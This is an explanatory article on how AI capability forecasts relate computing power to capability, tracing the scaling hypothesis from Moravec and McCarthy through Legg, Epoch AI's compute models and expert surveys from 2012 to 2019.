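# The scaling hypothesis in AI forecasts: how expected capability per unit of compute changed

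## How a forecast turns computing power into capability

The scaling hypothesis in artificial intelligence (AI) research is the claim that simple, general learning methods become generally capable mainly through more computing power, more data and larger models. Forecasters who accept it expect much larger gains from added computing power than those who reject it. Before 2020, many forecasters assumed that general AI depended on new concepts, and they gave the hypothesis little weight or left it out. OpenAI built the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) largely by enlarging an existing design, and the larger models could do things that the smaller ones could not. Forecasters have argued since then about how far that pattern extends.

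Much of the argument depends on how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power, or "compute". Forecast models usually use the inverse, the amount of compute that a capability requires.

### Training compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which developers train on examples. A network starts as a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into dogs and cats. It is hard to write exact rules for telling them apart, but the network can learn to do so from a million labelled pictures. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the right answer is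 the next token, which is a word or part of one.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Forecasters count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures the speed of hardware. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations per second, so the total is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

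Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times as much text, therefore takes a hundred times the compute. According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, and multiplying the two rates gives a little over five. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3.

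### The basic forecast

A basic compute-based forecast makes one comparison: a capability arrives in the first year in which the effective compute available to a developer exceeds the compute that the capability requires. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) applies this to transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. The condition for year t is

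A_t × I_t × F_t > T

Here, I is the spending on a training run in dollars, and F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Their product is physical compute, the number of operations the chips carry out. A is the gain from algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Multiplying physical compute by A gives effective compute, the number of operations a developer would need to get the same result with the old algorithms. T is the requirement.

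Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run in 2023 cost $61 million and that each dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP, for a total of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If researchers then found a way to reach the same performance with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency (A) would double, and the same $61 million would count as about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The left-hand side consists of trends with historical data, but nobody has measured T because nobody has built transformative AI. Epoch AI makes the same division in its guide to biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast model, which uses the human brain to help estimate T. The guide treats estimating how much compute will be affordable as relatively easy, and estimating how much is required as much harder.

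Forecasters don't know these quantities exactly, so they give each one a range of possible values. The *Direct Approach* model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates whether effective compute has passed T by a given year, and repeats this many times. The probability for that year is the share of draws in which effective compute has passed T. New evidence can change a range. Epoch AI, for example, adjusted its distribution for T because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. But every draw assumes that T is finite and that a developer who passes it gets the capability. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the model's output as its authors' all-things-considered view.

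Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on a related model, states the underlying assumption that more effective compute means more intelligence. Epoch AI gives several reasons for basing forecasts on compute. Many algorithms that succeeded in the past decade were much older and became competitive only once researchers had more compute to run them. By its 2022 count, compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Compute also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

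The point about old algorithms is the strongest. Compute is convenient to forecast because it has a standard unit, but that isn't evidence that compute is what matters. The two growth figures measure how fast each input grew, not how much it added to ability. In 2021, Karnofsky thought Cotra's method was the best available, but he still listed the assumption that "computing power is the bottleneck" among the ways it could mislead. A developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task. That last step might be prohibitively difficult for work such as scientific research.

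### Strong scaling, weak scaling and the breakthrough view

The scaling hypothesis is about whether T is finite for present methods. *The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes a strong form of it from a weak one.

The **strong scaling hypothesis** holds that a scalable architecture, meaning a network design that works fairly uniformly across many kinds of problem, already exists and only needs enlarging. Branwen's leading example is self-attention, which models such as GPT-3 use to relate each token to others. As developers train ever larger versions, the hypothesis predicts that more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. With text, a small predictor first learns letter frequencies and spelling, which easily remove a lot of error. Grammar and the associations between words come later. A model can only remove the remaining errors,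 such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, by acquiring something that works like knowledge of the world.

Branwen had long found this argument unpersuasive, and the essay lists ways it could fail. The necessary text might exceed all the text in existence, or the models might have to be larger by an absurd factor. Abstraction might also require an entirely different architecture, in which case present models would level off at poor performance whatever their size. Either of the first two problems would make T impractically large, while the third would leave T undefined for the present architecture.

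The **weak scaling hypothesis** holds that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, and that each piece then scales. The essay attributes this position to DeepMind, which it describes as rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. That is an outsider's reading of DeepMind's research, but the position is a coherent middle one. On this view, compute helps researchers find each algorithm and then scale it up, but compute alone is not enough.

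On the **breakthrough view**, general capabilities need new concepts that more compute does not supply. John McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would come. McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough if people knew how to program them. In terms of the formula, he thought the world had passed T by about 1977, yet it still lacked human-level AI. In undated slides, he wrote that neither the next 1,000-fold increase in computer speed nor bigger neural nets would bring human-level AI. He estimated that it would take "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

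The term A covers only one kind of new idea. Forecasters measure algorithmic progress as a reduction in the operations needed to reach the same performance, whereas McCarthy had in mind performance that existing methods would not reach with any number of operations. The weak scaling hypothesis also differs from the breakthrough view, although both call for inventions. Under the weak scaling hypothesis, a laboratory works through a list of brain functions and can guess at a schedule. Branwen guessed that DeepMind would need another decade or two. Forecasters have no such list for a missing fundamental idea, so they can't estimate its arrival in the same way.

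### A wider range or another branch

Forecasters who are unsure which of these positions is right can express the doubt in two ways, and statisticians have long distinguished them. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, divides a statistical model into structural assumptions, S, and quantities whose meaning depends on those assumptions. Analysts routinely put ranges on the quantities. They less often admit doubt about S: they pick the structure that looks best, carry on as if they knew it to be correct, and end up with intervals that are too narrow. Draper's remedy is to average over structures, weighting each by its probability. For a finite list of structures this is

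p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, S) × p(S | x)

where y is the unknown, x is what the analyst knows, and the sum runs over the list. The last factor is the branch weight.

His example is a forecast of the price of oil. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios. Their report concentrated on a single "reference" scenario. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives a price of about $39 for 1986, with 90% limits of roughly $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. Although the range was $24 wide, it covered only one account of supply, demand and growth. Anyone who relied on it in effect gave zero weight to the other eleven scenarios, one of which was rather like what happened.

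Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reduce the matter to two branches. Their subject is catastrophic risk. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe X, the figure holds only if the argument A behind it is sound, so the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The correction is large because the original estimate was so small. As Ord and colleagues point out, it would barely change an estimate of 10%.

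The same formula works for arrival dates. Here is an invented example with round numbers. Enough compute for some capability will be available in 12 years. If scale suffices, the capability arrives then. On the breakthrough view it also needs an idea, which has a 2% chance of arriving each year. With weight w on "scale suffices", the chance of arrival by year t, for any t from 12 onwards, is

w + (1 − w) × (1 − 0.98^t)

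| Weight on "scale suffices" | Median wait | Chance of arrival within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 34 years | 26% |
| 10% | about 29 years | 34% |
| 50% | 12 years | 63% |

Giving the scaling view a 10% weight lowers the median by about five years. Any weight above about 36% lowers it to 12 years, when the compute becomes available. As in the catastrophe case, a modest weight on scaling matters more when the breakthrough view gives a lower probability. If the idea had only a 0.2% chance of arriving each year, a 10% weight on scaling would raise the probability of reaching the capability within 15 years from 3% to 13%.

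If the weight stays at zero and the ranges are widened instead, uncertainty about when the compute will arrive cannot shorten the median wait. Even if the compute were available today, the median would still be 34 years and the 15-year chance 26%, because the idea would still be missing. Uncertainty about the idea shortens the wait slightly. With even odds that the yearly chance of finding it is 1% or 4%, the median falls to about 32 years and the 15-year chance rises to 30%.

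Karnofsky argues, against the breakthrough view, that the need for breakthroughs makes a forecast too early only if researchers can't manage them in the period. If the idea in the example had a 10% chance of arriving each year, it would more likely than not be ready before the compute, and the median would be 12 years even with no weight on scale. So a wide enough range could produce the same early date, but only by assuming that invention might be fast. A forecaster who assumed this would still have no reason to expect a model a hundred times larger, built with the same methods, to do much that was new. McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years, for example, includes early dates but doesn't tie them to compute.

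An "unmodeled shift" is a change that a forecast misses because it left out, or nearly left out, the branch that occurred, and a wider range within the other branch would not have covered it. A forecaster who put 30% on scale and then saw scale succeed would not have missed a shift in this sense, because it is normal for a less favoured outcome to occur sometimes. A forecaster who accepted the scaling view but set T a hundred times too high would have made an error about a quantity, which a wider range for T could have covered.

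Leaving out a branch can be reasonable. Draper shows that even for ten yes-or-no observations, the space of possible models has more than 1,000 dimensions, so every analyst must give zero weight to nearly all of it. He proposes starting from one structure and expanding it in directions that the context suggests. The Stanford group had less excuse than most for the omission, since its own list already included a scenario close to the real outcome.

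## Before 2012: forecasts from hardware and forecasts from missing ideas

In February 1998, McCarthy posted a version of *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* to an online archive. He thought that computers were already fast enough and that researchers lacked ideas. The following month Hans Moravec, a roboticist he had once supervised, published a forecast that started from the opposite premise. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI researchers had spent thirty years on machines with barely the power of an insect's nervous system, so their slow progress was a poor guide to the future.

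### McCarthy's case for missing ideas

McCarthy wrote that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its designers don't understand the mental mechanisms that let people do it efficiently. In chess, one of his examples, human players divide a position into parts, study each part and then study how the parts interact. Chess programs couldn't do this, and made up for it with thousands of times as much computation. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used many millions of times as much. Go programs, which faced the same problem in a harder form, were still very bad in 2007. A hardware forecaster could count Deep Blue as progress towards human-level AI, but McCarthy compared computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

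He expected someone to eventually build a working "child machine" that would learn from reading and experience, an idea researchers had proposed as early as the 1940s. But a program can learn only what its formalism can represent, and he thought almost all existing learning systems could represent very little. If so, more examples or a faster computer would not remove the limit.

In slides, one copy of which is dated March 2004, McCarthy answered "no" to bigger neural nets and explained what he thought was missing. A human-level system would have to infer solid objects from flat images, absorb new information without a person redesigning the system, and reason about its own mental state. He applied these requirements to both logic programs and neural nets. He thought neural nets should work eventually, but only if researchers took a more general approach to them.

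According to Moravec, many longtime AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Armstrong and Sotala cite David Deutsch's later claim, made in 2012, that AI needed a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec needed a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. He took it from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its function unusually well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec reckoned that the retina checks about a million points of an image for edges or motion, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions per check. Matching the retina therefore takes

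1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

This is 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the near-equal match supported the estimate. The check is weak because he had no independent measurement of how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth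 might have seemed just as plausible.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. But supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person when real people were so much cheaper. He therefore based his forecast date on when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000.

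In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price takes between 26 and 27 doublings. That would happen in 2030 at the 18-month doubling time Hans Moravec reported for the 1980s, or in about 2017 at the 12-month doubling time he reported for the late 1990s. He predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030.

The 100 million MIPS is the speed needed to run a finished program, whereas T, the requirement in a compute-based forecast, is the total number of operations needed to train one. Moravec imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would work through large training sets and copy the results into many robots. He didn't estimate how long the training would take. Cotra's 2020 model was a later attempt at that estimate.

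### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI started slowly because its researchers had not benefited from the growth in computing power. By his count, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The early laboratories had some of the largest computers of their day. As funding tightened, researchers made do with cheaper machines of about the same speed, first a $100,000 Vax in the early 1980s and then a $10,000 workstation. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

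Moravec thought that programs gained abilities as computers became more powerful. Programs that read printed text became good when computers reached 10 MIPS, using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Chess programs had always had access to the largest machines, and they had improved steadily for forty years. Moravec credited this to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

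In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) objected that these cases were unrepresentative. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they saw that computer speed limited progress there. They had instead chosen problems they believed depended on how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no evidence that faster computers would help with those. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He said most human intelligence was unconscious and needed both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

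Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but maintained that computing power determined the rate of progress under existing conditions. He sketched a model in which a thousand researchers start with 100-MIPS machines that double in power every year, and reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If their funders dismiss all but ten and spend the savings on supercomputers, the remaining ten reach that level in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

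Even the leading hardware forecaster thought that AI needed many discoveries as well as computing power. Unlike McCarthy, he expected these discoveries to come steadily, from many people using better machines to make small improvements. The printed-text and chess examples support his view for similar tasks, but they don't resolve Hanson's point about the tasks that researchers had set aside.

### Why Moravec's date moved

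Anders Sandberg, another commentator, thought Moravec's estimate for the brain might be far too low. He multiplied the number of connections between groups of neurons in the cortex by their firing rate and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so at 18 months each, it delays the forecast date by only about ten years.

Moravec's assumptions about money mattered more. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed how his expectations had changed:

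| Time of estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Where the power would come from | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort spent in weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

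*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which Moravec published in 1978, made a bolder forecast than the second row suggests, with human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Between 1974 and 1998, his estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold, while the budget he assumed fell more than a millionfold, from billions of dollars to $1,000, as he came to believe that nobody would pay more. The smaller budget accounts for most of the delay in his forecasts.

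David Villa, a reader of the 1998 paper, questioned that belief. He thought $20 million was a small price for proving that human-level AI was possible. Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions, that no one in power expected a return, and that spending more brought only linear gains while waiting brought exponential ones. He was right about the funders of 1998. But companies did pay once they expected a return, and their spending has driven most of the growth in training compute since 2020.

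By 2004 several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 operations a second, Moravec's mid-1980s figure for the whole brain, and none of them ran a human-level AI. McCarthy could take this as support for his view that AI was missing ideas. Moravec replied that roboticists had no access to such machines, and that his own company's vehicles ran on about a billion operations a second, the brainpower of a guppy. The absence of a human-level AI doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody had tried to build one on those supercomputers.

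### What the hardware would run

The obvious objection to all such estimates is that a computer as powerful as a brain is useless without the right program. Wlodzislaw Duch raised this objection to Moravec in the peer commentary, writing that speed was necessary but so was the proper structure, and that researchers still didn't know how to represent complex knowledge or common sense. He pointed to Japan's "fifth generation" computer project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but had achieved little.

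The first of Moravec's two replies was that scale mattered more than most AI researchers thought. A mouse brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a human one, yet nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, and AI programs had been running with about a hundred-millionth of the human brain's computing power. This shows that a program on a very small computer would probably fail whatever its design, but not that a program on a large computer would succeed.

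His second reply was that evolution had produced intelligence through small steps, each useful in itself, in at most 10^18 survival experiments. If blind trial and error could do this, he argued, engineers could too, especially since they could study the biological solutions. He expected a commercial robot industry to take those steps over about four decades. The argument is good evidence that engineers could build intelligence in small steps, but it is little evidence of how long they would take.

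Moravec expected programs to learn most of their content from examples, but he named no general method that would turn computing power into intelligence. He told Sandberg that, for robots, learning systems specialised for particular situations seemed much better than neural nets. His forecast gave no particular reason to expect much from a large neural network trained on text.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, gave the best-known version of the hardware forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted human-level AI in 2029. He also extrapolated the price of computing and compared it with estimates of the brain's power. For the software, he mainly expected scientists to work out the brain's methods from ever better scans. Computing power would help, but the design would come from neuroscience. McCarthy replied directly to Kurzweil in his slides, answering "No" to the question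 of whether AI had a "Moore's law", a steady doubling like that of computer hardware.

On 7 December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg revisited his ten-year-old forecast that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025, in a blog post titled *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He now gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, with a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036.

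Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He therefore concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help them search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

Legg's first candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain uses a form of it called temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one. Experts told him that they would understand the brain's version within ten years. His second candidate was a substitute for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he called the "really tough nut". He doubted that neuroscientists would explain the cortex soon,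 but he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would develop something to fill its role, perhaps from deep belief networks. These are neural networks with many layers that learn structure from unlabelled data. He had read that graphics cards could already train them about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

In a London talk that October, Legg had described how algorithms and hardware might together produce superhuman AI. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarises his scenario. Research groups would develop brain-like systems on desktop machines capable of 10^15 operations per second. The most promising groups would then get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster, and superhuman AI might appear suddenly. In this scenario, researchers must first invent the right algorithms, which then gain a great deal from a larger machine. This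 puts Legg close to the weak scaling hypothesis.

In a comment on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman questioned Legg's narrow range. He wrote that other people with comparable knowledge disagreed, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong if he was 90% confident in an 18-year window. Legg answered that few people followed neuroscience, AI design and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted a likely selection bias. His range left at most a 10% chance that the algorithms would take longer than 27 years, so he gave McCarthy's view very little weight.

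Legg kept the same average and most likely year at the end of both 2010 and 2011. In 2011 he added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. He told an interviewer that human-level AI had a 10% chance of existing by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. The 2050 date is much later than the end of the 2009 range.

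### More data for the same algorithms

Meanwhile, researchers in language processing were finding that more data greatly improved existing methods. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill, at Microsoft, observed that most researchers in the field developed and compared their algorithms on a million words of text or less. Banko and Brill assembled a billion words from news articles, scientific abstracts and other English texts.

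Their task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". It suited the experiment because nobody had to label the training data by hand. A published sentence almost always contains the right word, so a program can hide that word and use it as the answer. Banko and Brill trained four standard learning methods on growing portions of the text. Three used the words surrounding the gap and short phrases near it, while the fourth used only the word before and the word after.

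Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of text, so each tenfold increase in text added a similar number of percentage points. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how to divide their effort between better algorithms and larger collections of text. Their companion study, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (2001), examined the errors that remained after training on the full collection, to find out when current methods would stop benefiting from more text.

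Eight years later, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued more generally that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people already produce large numbers of transcripts and translations for their own purposes.

This was evidence against judging algorithms on small data sets, and it gave the scaling view a measured curve, which Moravec's forecast lacked. But choosing between "then" and "than" is a narrow skill, and a program that gets better at it doesn't gain other abilities. Neither pair of results came with a forecast of general AI. A forecaster in 2009 could have accepted all of them and still agreed with McCarthy that understanding language required something new.

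### The Uncertain Future

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) tried to combine the separate considerations in one probabilistic model. They complained that well-known futurists each described a single course of events with great confidence, and that Kurzweil gave ranges of dates without probabilities. Their web application, The Uncertain Future, asked users for a probability distribution over each input and calculated what those beliefs implied about when AI would arrive.

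The inputs included how long Moore's law would last, how much computation it would take to model the brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption was. Users could also allow for scientists enhancing human intelligence and so speeding up research. For subjects they knew little about, they could consult a list of expert estimates beside the entry box.

Rayhawk and colleagues wanted to keep users from neglecting the broad "everything else" category of events. Their method helped with the ranges, and many users found that the story they had thought most likely accounted for less than half of their total probability. But the designers fixed the model's structure in advance and let users choose only its parameters. In their description, computing power enters through the amount needed to model a brain. They mention no input for a general learning method that improves as developers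 enlarge it, and they don't say whether enough computing power could produce AI without a new idea. A user who thought it could might bring the date forward by entering a low requirement for modelling the brain, but that would express a different belief.

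## 2012 to 2019: what expert surveys and forecast models assumed

McCarthy wrote in 2007 that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, but he gave no figures. Several groups surveyed researchers about human-level AI over the following years, but the results offer only limited support for his claim because the groups mostly asked when it would arrive. A few questions concerned what it would require, but none directly addressed whether larger versions of existing methods would be enough.

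### Which approaches researchers expected to matter

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to asking. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a questionnaire to about 550 people, and 170 replied. Some had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others belonged to a Greek association of AI researchers or were among the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. These are nine of them:

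| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science, the study of the mind | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several cognitive abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

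Someone who accepted the scaling hypothesis would probably have ticked neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. Müller and Bostrom don't report how many respondents ticked all three, but the share was at most the 35.5% who ticked large datasets, and it may be much lower. Respondents could also tick cognitive science, so even those who ticked all three may not have thought these were sufficient.

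The share who chose unknown methods, 32.5%, is the survey's closest measure of support for McCarthy's side, but it is a poor one. A respondent could think an unknown method might contribute a lot without thinking it indispensable. Someone who was sure a new concept was needed, but expected it to come from the study of the mind, might have chosen only cognitive science.

Müller and Bostrom thought the particular options mattered little. They put the question first partly so that people would think about what such a machine would involve before naming a date. They also wanted to see whether people who favoured a given approach gave earlier or later dates, and found no relevant correlation. Some respondents don't seem to have considered the list carefully, since about 30 ticked "no method will ever contribute" but only seven ticked "never" when asked when there would be an even chance of the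 machine existing.

In 2006, the organisers of a conference marking fifty years of AI research asked participants when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished answers. Of 89 people, 5 said "today" and 19 said never. Nearly all the respondents therefore thought that some necessary understanding was missing, but the question assumed that machine thought required understanding the brain. Someone who expected a large network to learn without anyone understanding the brain had no suitable answer.

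The 2012 survey may also have missed the firmest sceptics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied to do so, and three did. The dates they predicted were not consistently later than the others', but three people are too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented.

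### How much they credited to hardware

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 responded. Most of the questions again concerned dates, but one set covered the causes of past progress. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the results.

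The cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous ten years. The survey asked some respondents how much less progress AI would have made if the cost had fallen by only a factor of 5, and their median answer was 50% less. Other respondents imagined half as much progress in algorithms, described in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* as "conceptual insights being half as frequent", and their median answer was also 50%. The median was 40% for half the effort spent on training data, 40% for half the funding, and 30% for half as many researchers. Between 59 and 71 people answered each version.

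On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold fall in hardware costs is about 54% of a twentyfold fall. A respondent who thought that progress depended only on the logarithm of the fall in computing costs would therefore have answered about 46%. The median researcher gave hardware a slightly higher figure, equal to the one for new ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the field thought computing power barely mattered.

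But these researchers were explaining a decade of progress in tasks such as image and speech recognition. A person could credit half of that progress to hardware and still think that general intelligence needed a concept nobody had. The wording may also have influenced their answers, because the hardware question included 75% and 20% as sample answers, while the algorithms question included only 20%.

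For *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed 164 attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked, among other things, how much faster AI would progress if all researchers had unlimited computing resources, and 51.2% expected progress to speed up by 100% or more.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues correctly read the answers about unlimited compute as agreement that computing power helps. The answers also include the best evidence in any of these surveys that the scaling view was not common. In a compute-based forecast, unlimited compute immediately exceeds any finite requirement, so someone who thought existing methods only needed to be scaled up should have chosen the largest speed-up on offer. Yet 48.8% of respondents thought unlimited compute would not even double the rate of progress. They might have been thinking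 of other shortages, since the question gave them no extra data, but few people who put much weight on scale would have answered that way.

Answers to the companion question cast doubt on how carefully respondents had thought about compute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed them an OpenAI chart on which the compute used in notable training runs had doubled every three and a half months for six years. Respondents put the combined probability that this would continue for another ten years at more than 75%. Ten years at that pace is 34 doublings, or growth of about 20-billion-fold. If a training run cost $1 million at the start and computing then became a thousand times cheaper, the run at the end would cost $20 trillion. Earlier in the survey, the same respondents had predicted that AI able to do nearly all paid work was about fifty years away. If they had considered the two forecasts together,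 they would probably have changed at least one of them.

### Dates, and how the wording moved them

The main results of the surveys are hard to compare because each used a different standard:

| Year of survey | What AI must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
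| 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2138 |
| 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, with a single broadly capable system | 2068 |
| 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |

The choice of respondents affected the earliest date. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the most-cited authors, and 72 came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees might be inclined to expect early success. The most-cited authors gave 2050. Walsh surveyed larger groups of specialists using the same definition, and Grace and colleagues report his medians as 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

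The two dates for 2016 come from the same survey. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore have been no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later. The respondents who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps people picture "every task" as a list of things machines can nearly do already, but think of the difficulties when they consider a whole job.

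A smaller change, asking for a probability instead of a year, also affected the answers. According to AI Impacts, people asked when the chance of arrival would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while a separate group asked for the chance of arrival within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Because the answers were this unstable, a single date from these surveys is weak evidence of what the field believed. Respondents also did not know how widely their predictions varied. More than half thought their own view differed "not much" from the typical researcher's.

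A late forecast date doesn't show that the forecaster believed ideas were missing. Moravec's 1998 forecast put human-level machines about thirty years away because of the price of hardware, but someone waiting for a breakthrough could have chosen the same year. Grace and colleagues gave their own assumption in passing when they discussed whether experts can foresee AI at all, writing that AI progress "relies on scientific breakthroughs". They added that progress in many fields is regular over long periods even though nobody can predict the individual breakthroughs. On that view, a forecaster can extrapolate the rate of invention much as Moravec extrapolated hardware prices.

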